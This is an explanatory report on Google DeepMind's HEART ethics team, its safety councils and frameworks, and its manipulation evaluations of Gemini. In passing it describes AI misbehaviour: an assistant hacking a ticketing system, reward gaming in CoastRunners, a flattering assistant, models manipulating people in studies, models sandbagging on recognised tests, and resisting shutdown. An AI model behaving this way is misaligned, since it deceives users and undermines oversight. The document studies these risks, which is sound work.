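# HEART's place in Google DeepMind's safety and responsibility organization

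## From DeepMind's ethics researchers to HEART, 2017 to 2024

The Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART) is a group of philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists at Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models. Its members study what advanced AI systems should do, whose values they should act on, and how the spread of these systems will affect people and institutions. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, leads the team. Google has published little about where HEART sits in the company, and the available sources for the years up to 2024 are mostly job adverts, staff biographies and two messages from executives to employees.

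Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its two big AI research groups, DeepMind and the Brain team inside Google Research. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Demis Hassabis (2023), then DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that building more general AI safely would take greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. He named a vice-president of product and promised a scientific board to oversee research, but did not mention the ethics researchers.

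### Technical safety, ethics and responsibility work

Technical safety is the engineering problem of building a system that reliably does what its designers intend. *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, an older DeepMind page, divided this work into specification (stating the goal correctly), robustness (keeping to the goal in unexpected conditions or under attack) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system in use). Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which advertised for staff in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, does technical work on severe harms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

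AI ethics concerns what designers should intend. Responsibility work applies knowledge of both ethics and safety to particular projects. In its job listing *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, for example, DeepMind sought someone to work alongside its life-science teams, identify ethics and safety risks, and put mitigations in place. Responsibility work also includes internal review, such as that of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research and projects, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

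If an AI assistant can send email and spend money for its user, a safety researcher wants to know whether it will still follow instructions when it isn't being monitored. An ethicist asks what it should do when doing what the user wants would hurt someone else. Responsibility staff list the ways the planned product could do harm and work out what has to change before release.

Value alignment, one of HEART's main subjects, falls under both safety and ethics. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, Gabriel split it into a technical challenge (how to align a powerful system with human values) and a normative question (what or whose values to choose). He did not think engineers could solve the technical part and then hand the system to philosophers. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising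 a reward over time, fits fairly well with utilitarian ethics, which also involves maximising something, but badly with rights or any hard limit that a large enough reward should not override. A laboratory that commits to one training method may therefore make some moral theories much easier to build than others. Gabriel called these thoughts "quite tentative", since nobody had really tried to build a fully utilitarian or Kantian agent.

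He also denied that research into people's existing beliefs could answer the normative question. If engineers train a system to be fair and humble using examples of such conduct, someone still has to choose the examples, and that is already an ethical decision. Even a worldwide survey would not settle the question, because people have widely agreed on moral views that turned out to be mistaken. If Gabriel is right, an ethics team has a practical reason to want a place close to the engineers, because some of the options it might recommend are no longer available once they have settled the design.

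### Ethics & Society and the Ethics Research Team

Gabriel joined DeepMind in August 2017, according to me.sh's *Iason Gabriel*, a weak source that appears to be a machine-generated profile. The profile also lists him as a Senior Research Scientist from October 2018 to October 2020, which is consistent with the Future of Life Institute introducing him by that title in September 2020. Before DeepMind, he taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations.

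That October DeepMind opened a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, gave it two aims: to help the people who build AI apply ethics in their work, and to help the public foresee and steer the technology's effects. They planned to bring in scholars from the humanities and social sciences and to have a group of outside fellows advise the unit. DeepMind already had a technical safety team. In its review of the year, DeepMind (2017) called that team "established" and presented the new unit as a further step.

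Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that the unit had eight full-time researchers, six independent fellows and nine partner institutions, and planned to reach 25 full-time staff within a year. Quartz saw no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. DeepMind also had a separate internal ethics group, which critics had attacked for its secrecy.

Quartz's doubt fits the unit's launch better than its later work. By the time of its undated advert for a bioethicist, DeepMind described an Ethics & Society team that partnered with projects in every part of the organisation. The team's work by then included practical advice on the company's own research, though it may not have in the unit's first months.

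The "Ethics Research Team" existed by September 2020, when the Future of Life Institute named it as Gabriel's team. It is unclear whether it was part of Ethics & Society or a separate team alongside it. An older Social Science Research Council biography of William Isaac, another DeepMind research scientist, lists him on the "Ethics and Society Team", so that name covered researchers as well as project advisers.

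DeepMind advertised for an *Ethics Research Scientist* to produce peer-reviewed research on the ethics and social impact of AI, with particular attention to vulnerable and marginalised groups. The advert survives as an undated job-board copy. Recruits would also help design and run ethics training, write case studies mainly for internal use, and work with other researchers on the design of experiments. DeepMind credited its team of ethics researchers with promoting good practice "by supporting training and review processes", so they had a recognised but supporting role in internal review.

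### Google gathers its responsibility researchers

After the 2023 merger, DeepMind's ethics and responsibility researchers were in Google DeepMind, while Google Research kept its own Responsible AI teams. In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

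The move accompanied a larger one, in which Google brought the Google Research teams that built models into Google DeepMind so that the work needing the most computing power would happen in one place. If the Responsible AI teams had stayed behind, they would have been in a different organisation from the people whose models they studied. Pichai wanted changes to how these teams worked "at crucial points in the development cycle", and expected clearer accountability and a stronger feedback loop between models, products and users.

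Pichai added that other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety team, where the company was putting more money into testing. From spring 2024, Google therefore had responsibility researchers alongside the model builders and other responsibility staff in a central department that served the whole company.

Pichai's reason resembles the one that follows from Gabriel's 2020 argument, but Pichai was talking about something different, namely making products accurate and trustworthy and speeding up work. Being in the same organisation also does not guarantee that a team will be heard. The note moved the Responsible AI teams but gave them no new powers.

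### The new name, the leader and the known members

Google does not seem to have announced HEART's creation, so the name can only be dated from biographies and the job advert. *Iason Gabriel*, an undated page from MINT, a research group with which Gabriel is affiliated, lists him as a Staff Research Scientist "at Google DeepMind", still in the Ethics Research Team. The page must date from April 2023 or later, because the merged company got its name that month. The HEART job advert had a deadline of 8 November 2024, so the new name probably came into use between those two dates.

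It is hard to narrow the dates further. The biography of Gabriel in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*, from March 2024, does not name a team. Neither does TIME's *Iason Gabriel*, a short profile of 5 September 2024 that called him the company's "point-man" on the philosophical side of alignment. The early limit is also somewhat uncertain, because people often update the employer in an old biography and leave the rest unchanged.

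The idea that HEART is the Ethics Research Team under another name is also an inference. The case for it is good, since the same researcher was working on the same subjects at the same company. But in the older biographies Gabriel works in the Ethics Research Team, and in the later ones he leads HEART. The team could have been renamed and Gabriel promoted, or he could have left it to run a new one.

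Gabriel leads HEART. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI introduced him as the team's leader for the 2026–27 series of its *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*. It gave his title as Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind and his subjects as value alignment, distributive justice, the ethics of language and human rights.

Among the other researchers, Matija Franklin is the most clearly public member of HEART. On the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Franklin reports being a research scientist at HEART and working on the social effects of advanced AI, its alignment with human values, and the design and deployment of AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf).

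Several philosophers who work on subjects close to HEART's do not mention the team on their own pages. Keeling, who led a large 2024 report on AI assistants with Gabriel and Arianna Manzini, lists Google as employer. Kasirzadeh holds a post at Carnegie Mellon University and is also a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Shevlin (2026), who joined Google DeepMind that year, works on machine minds, human-AI relationships, and readiness for AGI. Any of them might belong to HEART, but writing a paper with its leader or being a philosopher at the same company is not enough to show membership. Counting co-authors as members would probably overstate the team's size.

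### The late-2024 job advert

The fullest description of HEART from this period is in Google DeepMind's job advert for an AI ethics researcher, *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment*. The advert survives only on job boards. Two boards have the same description of the team and the same list of duties, so a copying error is unlikely. One copy gives the location as London.

Google DeepMind placed HEART in "GDM responsibility research (R2)", a group for interdisciplinary research and technology that advances safe and beneficial AI. The advert came about half a year after Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams. R2 may have been the group that received them, but this is a guess from the timing and the name.

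The company asked HEART to anticipate the wider effects of advanced AI, align the technology with human values, and guide its design and deployment. The team led work on AI agents, advanced assistants and value alignment, in partnership with the foundational research, safety and policy teams. Staff came from philosophy, political science, computer science, and science and technology studies (the social study of how people make and use technology). Applicants needed a doctorate, strong publications, knowledge of the technical field, and the ability to write about complex material for different audiences.

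Two of the seven duties were ordinary research work, proposing and leading projects and publishing. Two others involved how the company operated. The recruit would use "institutional processes" inside and outside Google DeepMind to improve foresight and preparedness for advanced AI, and would contribute to the company's "planning, development and evaluation practices", where evaluation means testing systems. The other three involved working with others: finding ways to support other teams, joining working groups and policy work, and collaborating with colleagues in research, safety, policy and responsibility.

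HEART's advert differed in emphasis from the older one for the Ethics Research Team. It added agents and assistants, and stressed preparing ahead of time. Its list of duties dropped ethics training, internal case studies, support for review and the special attention to vulnerable groups, though experience of including diverse communities' perspectives still counted in an applicant's favour. Instead of review, it listed planning, development and evaluation, which could involve a researcher earlier, while colleagues are still deciding what to build. Two adverts are weak evidence of a change in a team's role, and HEART may well have continued to help with reviews without Google DeepMind mentioning it to applicants.

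Google DeepMind did not give R2's reporting line, so a reader cannot tell whether its head answered to the company's research leaders or to its responsibility leaders. The list of colleagues fits either arrangement. It names "Responsibility" as a team the recruit would work with, which could mean that HEART stood outside that team, but a research group inside a larger responsibility organisation would also collaborate with the rest of it.

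The advert also omits the team's size and doesn't mention any power to approve a launch, require a change to a model, or hold back a project until the team's concerns are answered. Employers seldom list such powers in an advert for an early or mid-career researcher, who would not hold them personally, so their omission is only weak evidence that the team lacked them. The duties are stronger evidence. The recruit was to "contribute", "support" and "collaborate", and to find opportunities to be useful to other teams. A team with a fixed place in the approval process would have less need to look for such opportunities.

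## HEART beside the technical safety teams and the review councils, 2024 to mid-2026

Between 2024 and mid-2026, HEART was one of several groups at Google DeepMind that worked on how the company's models should behave and what harm they could do. The others had clearer formal jobs. One tested models for severe risks, another wrote rules for model behaviour, and review staff assessed projects for a council of senior people. HEART's documented role was research and advice, and no available source shows that it had a seat on either of the company's two safety councils or a formal duty to them.

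### ASAT and the Frontier Safety Framework

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) does the company's technical work on severe harms. It grew out of two earlier alignment teams. In early 2025, Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, was the executive sponsor.

Google DeepMind's July 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, described sub-teams that look for the causes of misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its designers did not intend), study what happens inside models, and build controls on the company's own AI agents. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gave an example of misalignment in which an assistant, asked to book cinema tickets, hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already have. It divided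 the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, and concentrated on the first two. HEART's interest in how AI affects institutions seems closest to structural risks, though no source shows that the company divided the work between the teams this way.

ASAT also advises executives on the risks of the company's AI systems through Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework uses "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Under the framework, staff check throughout a model's life whether it has reached one of these levels, and they plan the protections in advance. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels. These trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk is significant but below critical, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review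 of the new version.

For a model with critical capabilities, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. "The appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews the case, and the model can go on general release only if that body approves (Google DeepMind, February 2025). Google DeepMind (September 2025) added that its risk assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

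ASAT therefore supplies evidence and advice, and someone else approves the release. But its advice goes into a procedure that has to end in a decision, and no such procedure is documented for HEART. Even with this advantage, Shah thinks it is harder to get safety work implemented amid a company's competing constraints than to work out what to do, according to the summary of an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025.

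### The staff who write policy and assess projects

The Responsible Development and Innovation team (ReDI) turned ethical and safety concerns into working rules. Google DeepMind's job advert *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher*, online by October 2025, described a ReDI role studying risks from persuasion, personalisation, agents and robotics. The recruit would write "ideal model behaviour policies" to inform development and steer evaluations, turn them into training datasets and test procedures, and help model developers apply them. Of the jobs in the available adverts, this one, which was outside HEART, comes closest to turning HEART's kind of research into model policy.

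ReDI also ran the AGI Safety Council from day to day. In spring 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for an AGI Safety Manager in ReDI to manage the council's operation, write reports to inform its decisions, and help define how it worked. This was the council's first operational hire.

By June 2026 Google DeepMind also had an Emerging Impacts Team, according to its job advert *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind* (2026). The team's staff led ethics and safety reviews of projects, helped inform model policy and presented their assessments to the Responsibility and Safety Council. The team may have been part of ReDI, or ReDI under a new name, since their work overlaps. Neither group's adverts name its leader.

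The wider Responsibility organisation also had a role in testing. In another advert, Google DeepMind sought someone to run its frontier-risk red teaming programme, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

### Other researchers on AI and society

Google DeepMind also had places for social scientists and philosophers outside HEART. It advertised for researchers with experience of sociotechnical modelling, the study of how AI and society affect each other, to join a safety project in its Frontier AI unit. The project was on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. HEART was in a different part of the company, the responsibility research group (R2), according to its 2024 advert.

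Google DeepMind was hiring for a post-AGI research group in June 2026. *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026) describes a job studying how AGI could change political institutions, the economy, law and human relationships. The researcher would run experiments and develop systematic ways to measure these effects. Philosophers could apply, and the subject overlaps with HEART's work on the wider effects of advanced AI. The group's work seems to differ from HEART's in timing, since HEART was also supposed to guide the design and deployment of systems the company was already building.

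The two adverts describe research posts, name no leaders and mention no power over releases. Several groups at the company cover related subjects, so some of its ethical or social research may not be HEART's.

### How the two councils work

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its head of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). King was a senior director in April 2025 and a vice-president by March 2026. The company has not published the council's full membership or its rules of procedure, but its adverts and public statements show roughly how a review works.

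The review begins with the staff who prepare the assessment. Google DeepMind told applicants in *Emerging Impacts Manager, DeepMind* (2026) that they would lead reviews, "engage early with model teams" about effects on society, hold workshops and consult outside experts. The sources do not show what a project team has to submit, or which projects must go to the council. Google DeepMind says the council advises on its "highest impact work", so it seems likely that only some projects go to it.

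Staff then present the assessment to the RSC, which evaluates the project against the AI Principles, Google's published commitments on how it develops and uses AI. The council advises the research or product team and works with it on changes. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a somewhat stronger role, in which the council reviews ethics and safety assessments and also implements "relevant technical and policy mitigations". That suggests the council can get a project changed, but it doesn't establish that it can stop one.

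Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Applications built on the models go through other launch reviews. Google did not explain how an RSC recommendation reaches the forum or whether the forum has to follow it.

The AGI Safety Council (ASC), led by Legg, has a narrower remit: it analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures, with a focus on extreme harm. According to Dragan and colleagues, it works closely with the RSC to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. The ASC probably supplies the analysis of extreme risk and the RSC considers it alongside other factors, but this division is an inference, as is any view of what happens when the two councils disagree.

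In early 2025 Legg was both ASAT's executive sponsor and the head of the ASC, so technical safety researchers had a short route to that council. HEART had a similar route to the RSC only if R2 reported to King, which is unknown.

### Where HEART fits

The list of partner teams in HEART's 2024 advert is still the strongest evidence of its links, but Google DeepMind did not mention either council in that advert. An Emerging Impacts manager, by contrast, would "lead" reviews and support the RSC directly.

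People who represented the company's policies also knew of HEART's research. In the September 2024 presentation *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, Belias (2024), the head of product policy and partnerships, listed the Frontier Safety Framework and the report on AI assistants, co-written by Gabriel, as examples of responsible research. The slide shows that the company valued the report enough to promote it, but not that the report changed any product.

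Other links are plausible but undocumented. Emerging Impacts staff work with "internal experts" on best practice, and ReDI's policy researcher was to consult internal experts on new risks. HEART's philosophers, who study assistants, would be an obvious choice in both cases. In December 2025 the company agreed to study "socioaffective misalignment" with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The term means AI behaviour that harms people's wellbeing even though the system follows its instructions correctly. This is close to HEART's work, but Isaac and Larter did not say which team would do it.

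The best evidence for an ethicist on a review body predates HEART's first known mention. In June 2023 The Next Web (2023) reported that an internal DeepMind review committee included ethicists, engineers, safety experts and policy staff. The committee discussed changes to research and which projects needed outside advice. It was probably the RSC or its predecessor. Its ethicists could equally have come from Gabriel's team or from the responsibility staff, and the membership may have changed since.

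### An illustration: an assistant with long-term memory

In this hypothetical example, a team at Google DeepMind wants to build an assistant that remembers its user's conversations for years. In March a user tells it about a divorce, and in November the same user asks for help planning a holiday. An ethicist might ask whether the assistant should bring up the divorce, whether the user would expect it to remember, and whether being known so well will make the user rely on it too much. The project's route below combines documented duties with guesses.

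1. **Early design.** Emerging Impacts staff discuss possible harms with the project team. This is part of their documented job, but it is an inference that they would choose this project. It is also an inference that they would ask HEART for advice.
2. **Rules for behaviour.** A ReDI policy researcher drafts rules on what the assistant may remember and when it may mention it. ReDI's work did include personalisation. That HEART would comment on the draft, or that its research would shape it, is inferred.
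3. **Tests for severe risks.** If the assistant uses a new model, staff test that model under the Frontier Safety Framework, and ASAT advises executives on the results. That the memory feature would affect these tests is inferred. An ethicist could help to define harmful influence over a user, which is also an inference.
4. **Council review.** Review staff present an assessment to the RSC, which compares the project with the AI Principles and advises the team. It is an inference that this project would be important enough to reach the council, and that the ASC would join in only if someone saw an extreme risk.
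5. **Launch.** The Launch Review forum decides on a new model. If the assistant runs on an existing model, a separate application review applies. Both routes are documented, but applying them to this project is an inference, and no source places a HEART researcher in either.

HEART would have its best chance of influence in the first two steps, while the engineers can still change how memory works. By the launch review, the ethicist's concern would matter mainly if someone had already written it into a policy or an assessment. The published process doesn't require decision-makers to ask for HEART's opinion or respond to it.

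Google has already released a product of this general kind, the Personal Intelligence feature, which lets the Gemini app draw on a user's personal data. According to Google, users choose which data sources to connect, can hold conversations without personalisation and can have their activity deleted automatically. A specialist group, the Novel AI Testing team, also built tests for personalised systems. An ethicist might recommend controls like these, but Google did not attribute them to HEART.

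### The Pentagon contract and the case for outside checks

All the bodies described so far belong to the company whose work they review. In June 2026 Google's contract with the Pentagon prompted Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind researcher, to criticise this arrangement for its lack of outside checks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the US Department of War had named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks.

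The AI Principles are part of the problem, because the RSC uses them as its standard and Google can rewrite them, as it did in February 2025. The revision replaced a list of applications the company would not pursue with broader language about governance, according to the security blog Hive Security, which is a weak source for this. The old list had included weapons. The council could therefore have to use its judgement on a project that would once have broken an explicit rule, even though it was still carrying out the same kind of review. Google said the update reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI.

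Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) in May that Google "can't veto usage" and had committed to modifying its safety filters for the government. If that is right, Google could carefully review how a model behaves for the public and later loosen its protections for one customer. Advice from HEART, or even a decision by the RSC, would then offer limited protection unless it also applied to the contract.

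Turner later resigned. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts that Turner proposed a framework that was never evaluated, and that Hassabis insisted the AI Principles "haven't changed". Google had by then publicly acknowledged updating them, so Hassabis may have meant that their underlying purpose was the same or that they hadn't changed since the update. In a version of the essay for Transformer, an AI news publication, Turner also criticised Hassabis's decision to rely on trust and a seat at the table after failing to get formal safety guarantees from Google. As a participant in the dispute, Turner gives one side of it, but the objection fits what Google has published about its councils. Their known leaders are all executives, and the documents describe no outside body that can overrule them.

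Google's account of its governance includes outsiders. Apollo Research and other independent evaluators assessed Gemini 3, the UK AI Security Institute had early access to it, and Google published a report on why it considered the model safe to release. Members of Alphabet's board and senior managers sit on Google's AGI Futures Council, which gives recommendations on long-term risks.

These arrangements answer part of the criticism. Outside testers can find dangers that employees missed, and a published report lets other experts check the company's reasoning. But the tests and reports cover what a model can do, while the Pentagon dispute was about who may use it and on what terms. Google has not said that any outsider can block a release or a contract.

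Some employees have since sought influence through unions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), two unions asked a British arbitration body in November 2026 to help trigger a recognition ballot covering about 1,000 Google DeepMind staff, after employees objected to military contracts. The company replied that it had listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith. Compulsory union recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so a successful ballot would not by itself give the unions a place in ethics reviews.

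## How the team's ideas reached model policy and evaluation, 2024 to 2026

HEART has no documented power over releases, so its ideas affect Gemini mainly when other teams adopt them. The best evidence of its influence is in evaluation, which its 2024 job advert asked recruits to contribute to. Google tests its models for harmful manipulation and has stated that the tests build on a 2024 paper. Matija Franklin, now a HEART researcher, co-wrote that paper, but did so while at University College London, and most of the other authors worked elsewhere in Google. There is much weaker evidence that HEART's ideas have changed how Gemini behaves.

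### Choosing principles among people who disagree

The philosophy behind the team's work predates its name. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considered six things an AI system could align with and found problems with the first five. A system that follows instructions literally may miss what the person meant. One agent, trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, circled collecting points and never finished the race. Following people's intentions works better, but people can intend harm. Preferences inferred from behaviour can also include harming others, and people sometimes choose things that hurt themselves, while deprived people may learn to want little. Correcting these preferences for missing information does not remove malice. Aligning with a person's objective interests comes closer, but stealing can be in someone's interest and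 still be wrong.

The sixth option is values, meaning what the system morally ought to do according to an individual or a society. Gabriel favoured it partly because a moral principle can combine the other options. Such a principle might, for example, let people direct the system as they like unless doing so would harm someone else.

People disagree about values, so someone has to choose which ones an AI system follows. Gabriel argued that the task was to find a fair way to select principles that people with different reasonable beliefs could endorse, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it in. That makes alignment partly a political problem. A company that built its own morality into a widely used system would impose it on users, even if that morality happened to be correct. In 2025 Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this view into an account of alignment as the fair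 treatment of claims.

### Four parties and eight kinds of misalignment

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues applied this approach to assistants that plan and act for their users. The report's 57 authors include Helen King, co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council. It came out months before the first known mention of HEART.

Much earlier work on alignment considered one system and either one person or one group. The 2024 report considers four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society, including people who never use the product. An assistant should be "loyal but not too loyal" to its user. It is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. These cases give eight kinds of misalignment.

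| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | User | The system manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| AI system | Society | The system manipulates the user in a way that spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user gains the means to dominate other people |
| Developer | User | The system manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | The developer profits while undermining valuable institutions |
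| Society | User | The system restricts the user too much for the sake of national security |
| Nobody | User | The system breaks and injures the user |
| Nobody | Society | The system treats people unfairly, with no benefit to anyone |

The list of forms of misalignment does not include benefiting the user at the developer's expense. Strong privacy protections might deprive a company of valuable data and make the product unprofitable, but the assistant could still be well aligned. The developer's commercial interests therefore count for less than the claims of users and society.

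The word "disproportionately" is hard to apply because every useful assistant favours its user to some extent, and the account has no formula for how much is too much. Gabriel and colleagues thought intuition would often be enough to spot a failure. For the underlying standard, they proposed principles with public support, which developers might find through democratic deliberation or by consulting the communities most affected. This standard is reasonable in political philosophy but not exact enough for an engineer who has to decide whether a model passes a test.

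### An illustration: an assistant that flatters its user

In this hypothetical example, which does not describe a Google product, a user plans to spend her savings on opening a café and asks an assistant what it thinks. The rent would take most of the expected income. The assistant calls the plan inspired, doesn't mention the rent and asks to hear more. She enjoys this and comes back every evening.

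The developer gained a more frequent customer, but the user didn't get the honest opinion she needed. This is the fourth kind of misalignment in the table. It could happen without anyone at the company intending it if training rewarded whatever kept people talking. Her behaviour suggests that she is satisfied, so Gabriel's distinction between preferences and interests matters here. If she borrows money and the café fails, other people lose too.

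The resulting rule would bar an assistant from rating a user's work more highly than the same work by a stranger, and from using praise to prolong a conversation.

To detect a breach, testers could submit the same plan many times, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a stranger's, and compare the ratings. They could also have simulated users say goodbye and count how often the assistant responds with new compliments. A study would then randomly assign real people to a flattering or a plain-spoken version. If the flattered group stayed longer but was worse at spotting the problem with the rent, the flattery would be doing harm.

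The testers would still have to decide how large a gap in the ratings to allow, since a little extra warmth towards a nervous beginner may be harmless.

### Manipulation, from concept to threshold

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) supplied the concepts for Google's later tests. They reviewed the research literature and held workshops with academics from several fields, but ran no experiment. They kept the mechanisms that had clear links to persuasion.

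They distinguished rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide. Manipulation can cause what they called an outcome harm, such as a ruinous purchase. It also causes a process harm, whatever the outcome, because it bypasses the person's own reasoning. The paper concentrated on process harms. Technology companies had mostly dealt with outcomes, which are hard to judge in general because being persuaded to count calories, for example, may help one person and hurt another who is already underweight.

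The paper grouped the mechanisms into six families: trust and rapport (which includes flattery), human-likeness, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, and changes to how a choice is presented.

The paper is connected to HEART through shared authors. Its 20 authors came from Google DeepMind, other parts of Google and three universities. They included Franklin, as well as Gabriel's co-authors Keeling and Manzini. Gabriel was not an author, but El-Sayed and colleagues thanked him, among others, for feedback and contributions.

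In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the addition "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research into the mechanisms of manipulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites the El-Sayed paper as the basis for its analysis of this risk.

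Google narrowed the idea when it adopted it. A model reaches the threshold if someone could use it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google explained that the framework focuses on outcome harms because it is about capabilities. The framework also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a hostile user uses the model to manipulate other people. This differs from the café example, in which a developer profits from manipulating its own customers.

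In April 2026, Google DeepMind still described the threshold as exploratory. The "tracked" levels it introduced that month cover weapons and misalignment risks, but not manipulation. Manipulation that causes significant but not severe harm therefore doesn't trigger any formal level in the framework, although Google's other safety practices may cover it.

### What the manipulation tests found

When the category was new, a Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The Gemini 3 Pro report, released in November, included two kinds of test. One measured how often the model used manipulative techniques, and the other measured whether it changed people's minds.

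For the second test, Google recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a position and could use manipulative techniques, while the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers recorded whether they would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause. Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were well below the level that would trigger an alert.

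In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues published a much larger version, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Across nine studies, they tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two fictitious food supplements. About a third read one-sided flashcards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal and, in half of these conversations, explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques.

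The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In finance, both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions than the flashcards did, and persuaded more people to stake a small bonus on their investment strategy. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures, but neither had a statistically significant effect on donations. On health, the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the flashcards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The health flashcards took the form of focus group reviews, which participants may have found unusually convincing.

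Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a test on British volunteers alone, like the one in the Gemini 3 Pro report, may not show how the model affects people elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It detected at least one in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made.

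El-Sayed and colleagues had expected manipulative methods to make bad outcomes more likely. The 2026 results count against any simple version of that claim, because more manipulation didn't reliably lead to more influence. They don't affect the other part of the argument, that manipulating people wrongs them even when it fails. If anything, the results strengthen the case for measuring both manipulation and influence, since neither reliably predicts the other.

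Another weakness is that the studies measure how far people's beliefs and actions changed, but cannot separate the effect of a manipulative technique from that of a good argument in the same conversation. The stakes were also low, because it would be unethical to seriously harm volunteers.

The evaluation's eight techniques do not include flattery, although the 2024 paper covered it. The assistant in the café example could therefore praise its user every evening without raising the count. Google may test for flattery elsewhere.

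King (2026) stated in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that these evaluations were the foundation for testing models including Gemini 3 Pro. HEART's part in the 2026 study is not well documented. Gabriel, Franklin, Keeling and Manzini are not among its 12 authors or the people they thank.

The 2026 study resembles the work that Gabriel and colleagues called for in the assistants report. They wanted more sociotechnical evaluation, which tests a system together with the people and institutions that use it, because most testing looked at the model alone. Akbulut, El-Sayed, Will Hawkins and Laura Weidinger co-wrote the study and had also worked on the report. But the study covers only conversations between one person and one chatbot, while the report also called for evaluation of interactions among many assistants and of effects on society. King wrote that the company would next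 study sound, images, video and the ability to act as an agent. HEART also studies agents, but that overlap alone does not establish a connection.

Gemini 3 Pro is now a year old, and its results may not hold for later models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section on whether the model recognises tests for weapons risks and deliberately underperforms. Similarly, a model that recognised a manipulation test might manipulate less than it would with an ordinary user.

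### Human-like behaviour

The assistants report has a chapter on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in things that are not human. Its concerns include assistants that pretend to have feelings and people becoming emotionally dependent on an assistant, especially if the developer makes money from keeping them attached.

El-Sayed and colleagues treated human-likeness as a mechanism of persuasion. A model can suggest that it has an inner life by saying "I", using a human name or showing emotion. They considered the process of persuasion harmful to the extent that the model gives a false impression of being human. They also accepted that a human-like assistant can persuade honestly, for example by giving good reasons to take the train. A sensible rule would therefore have to target the false impression, and could allow a friendly tone.

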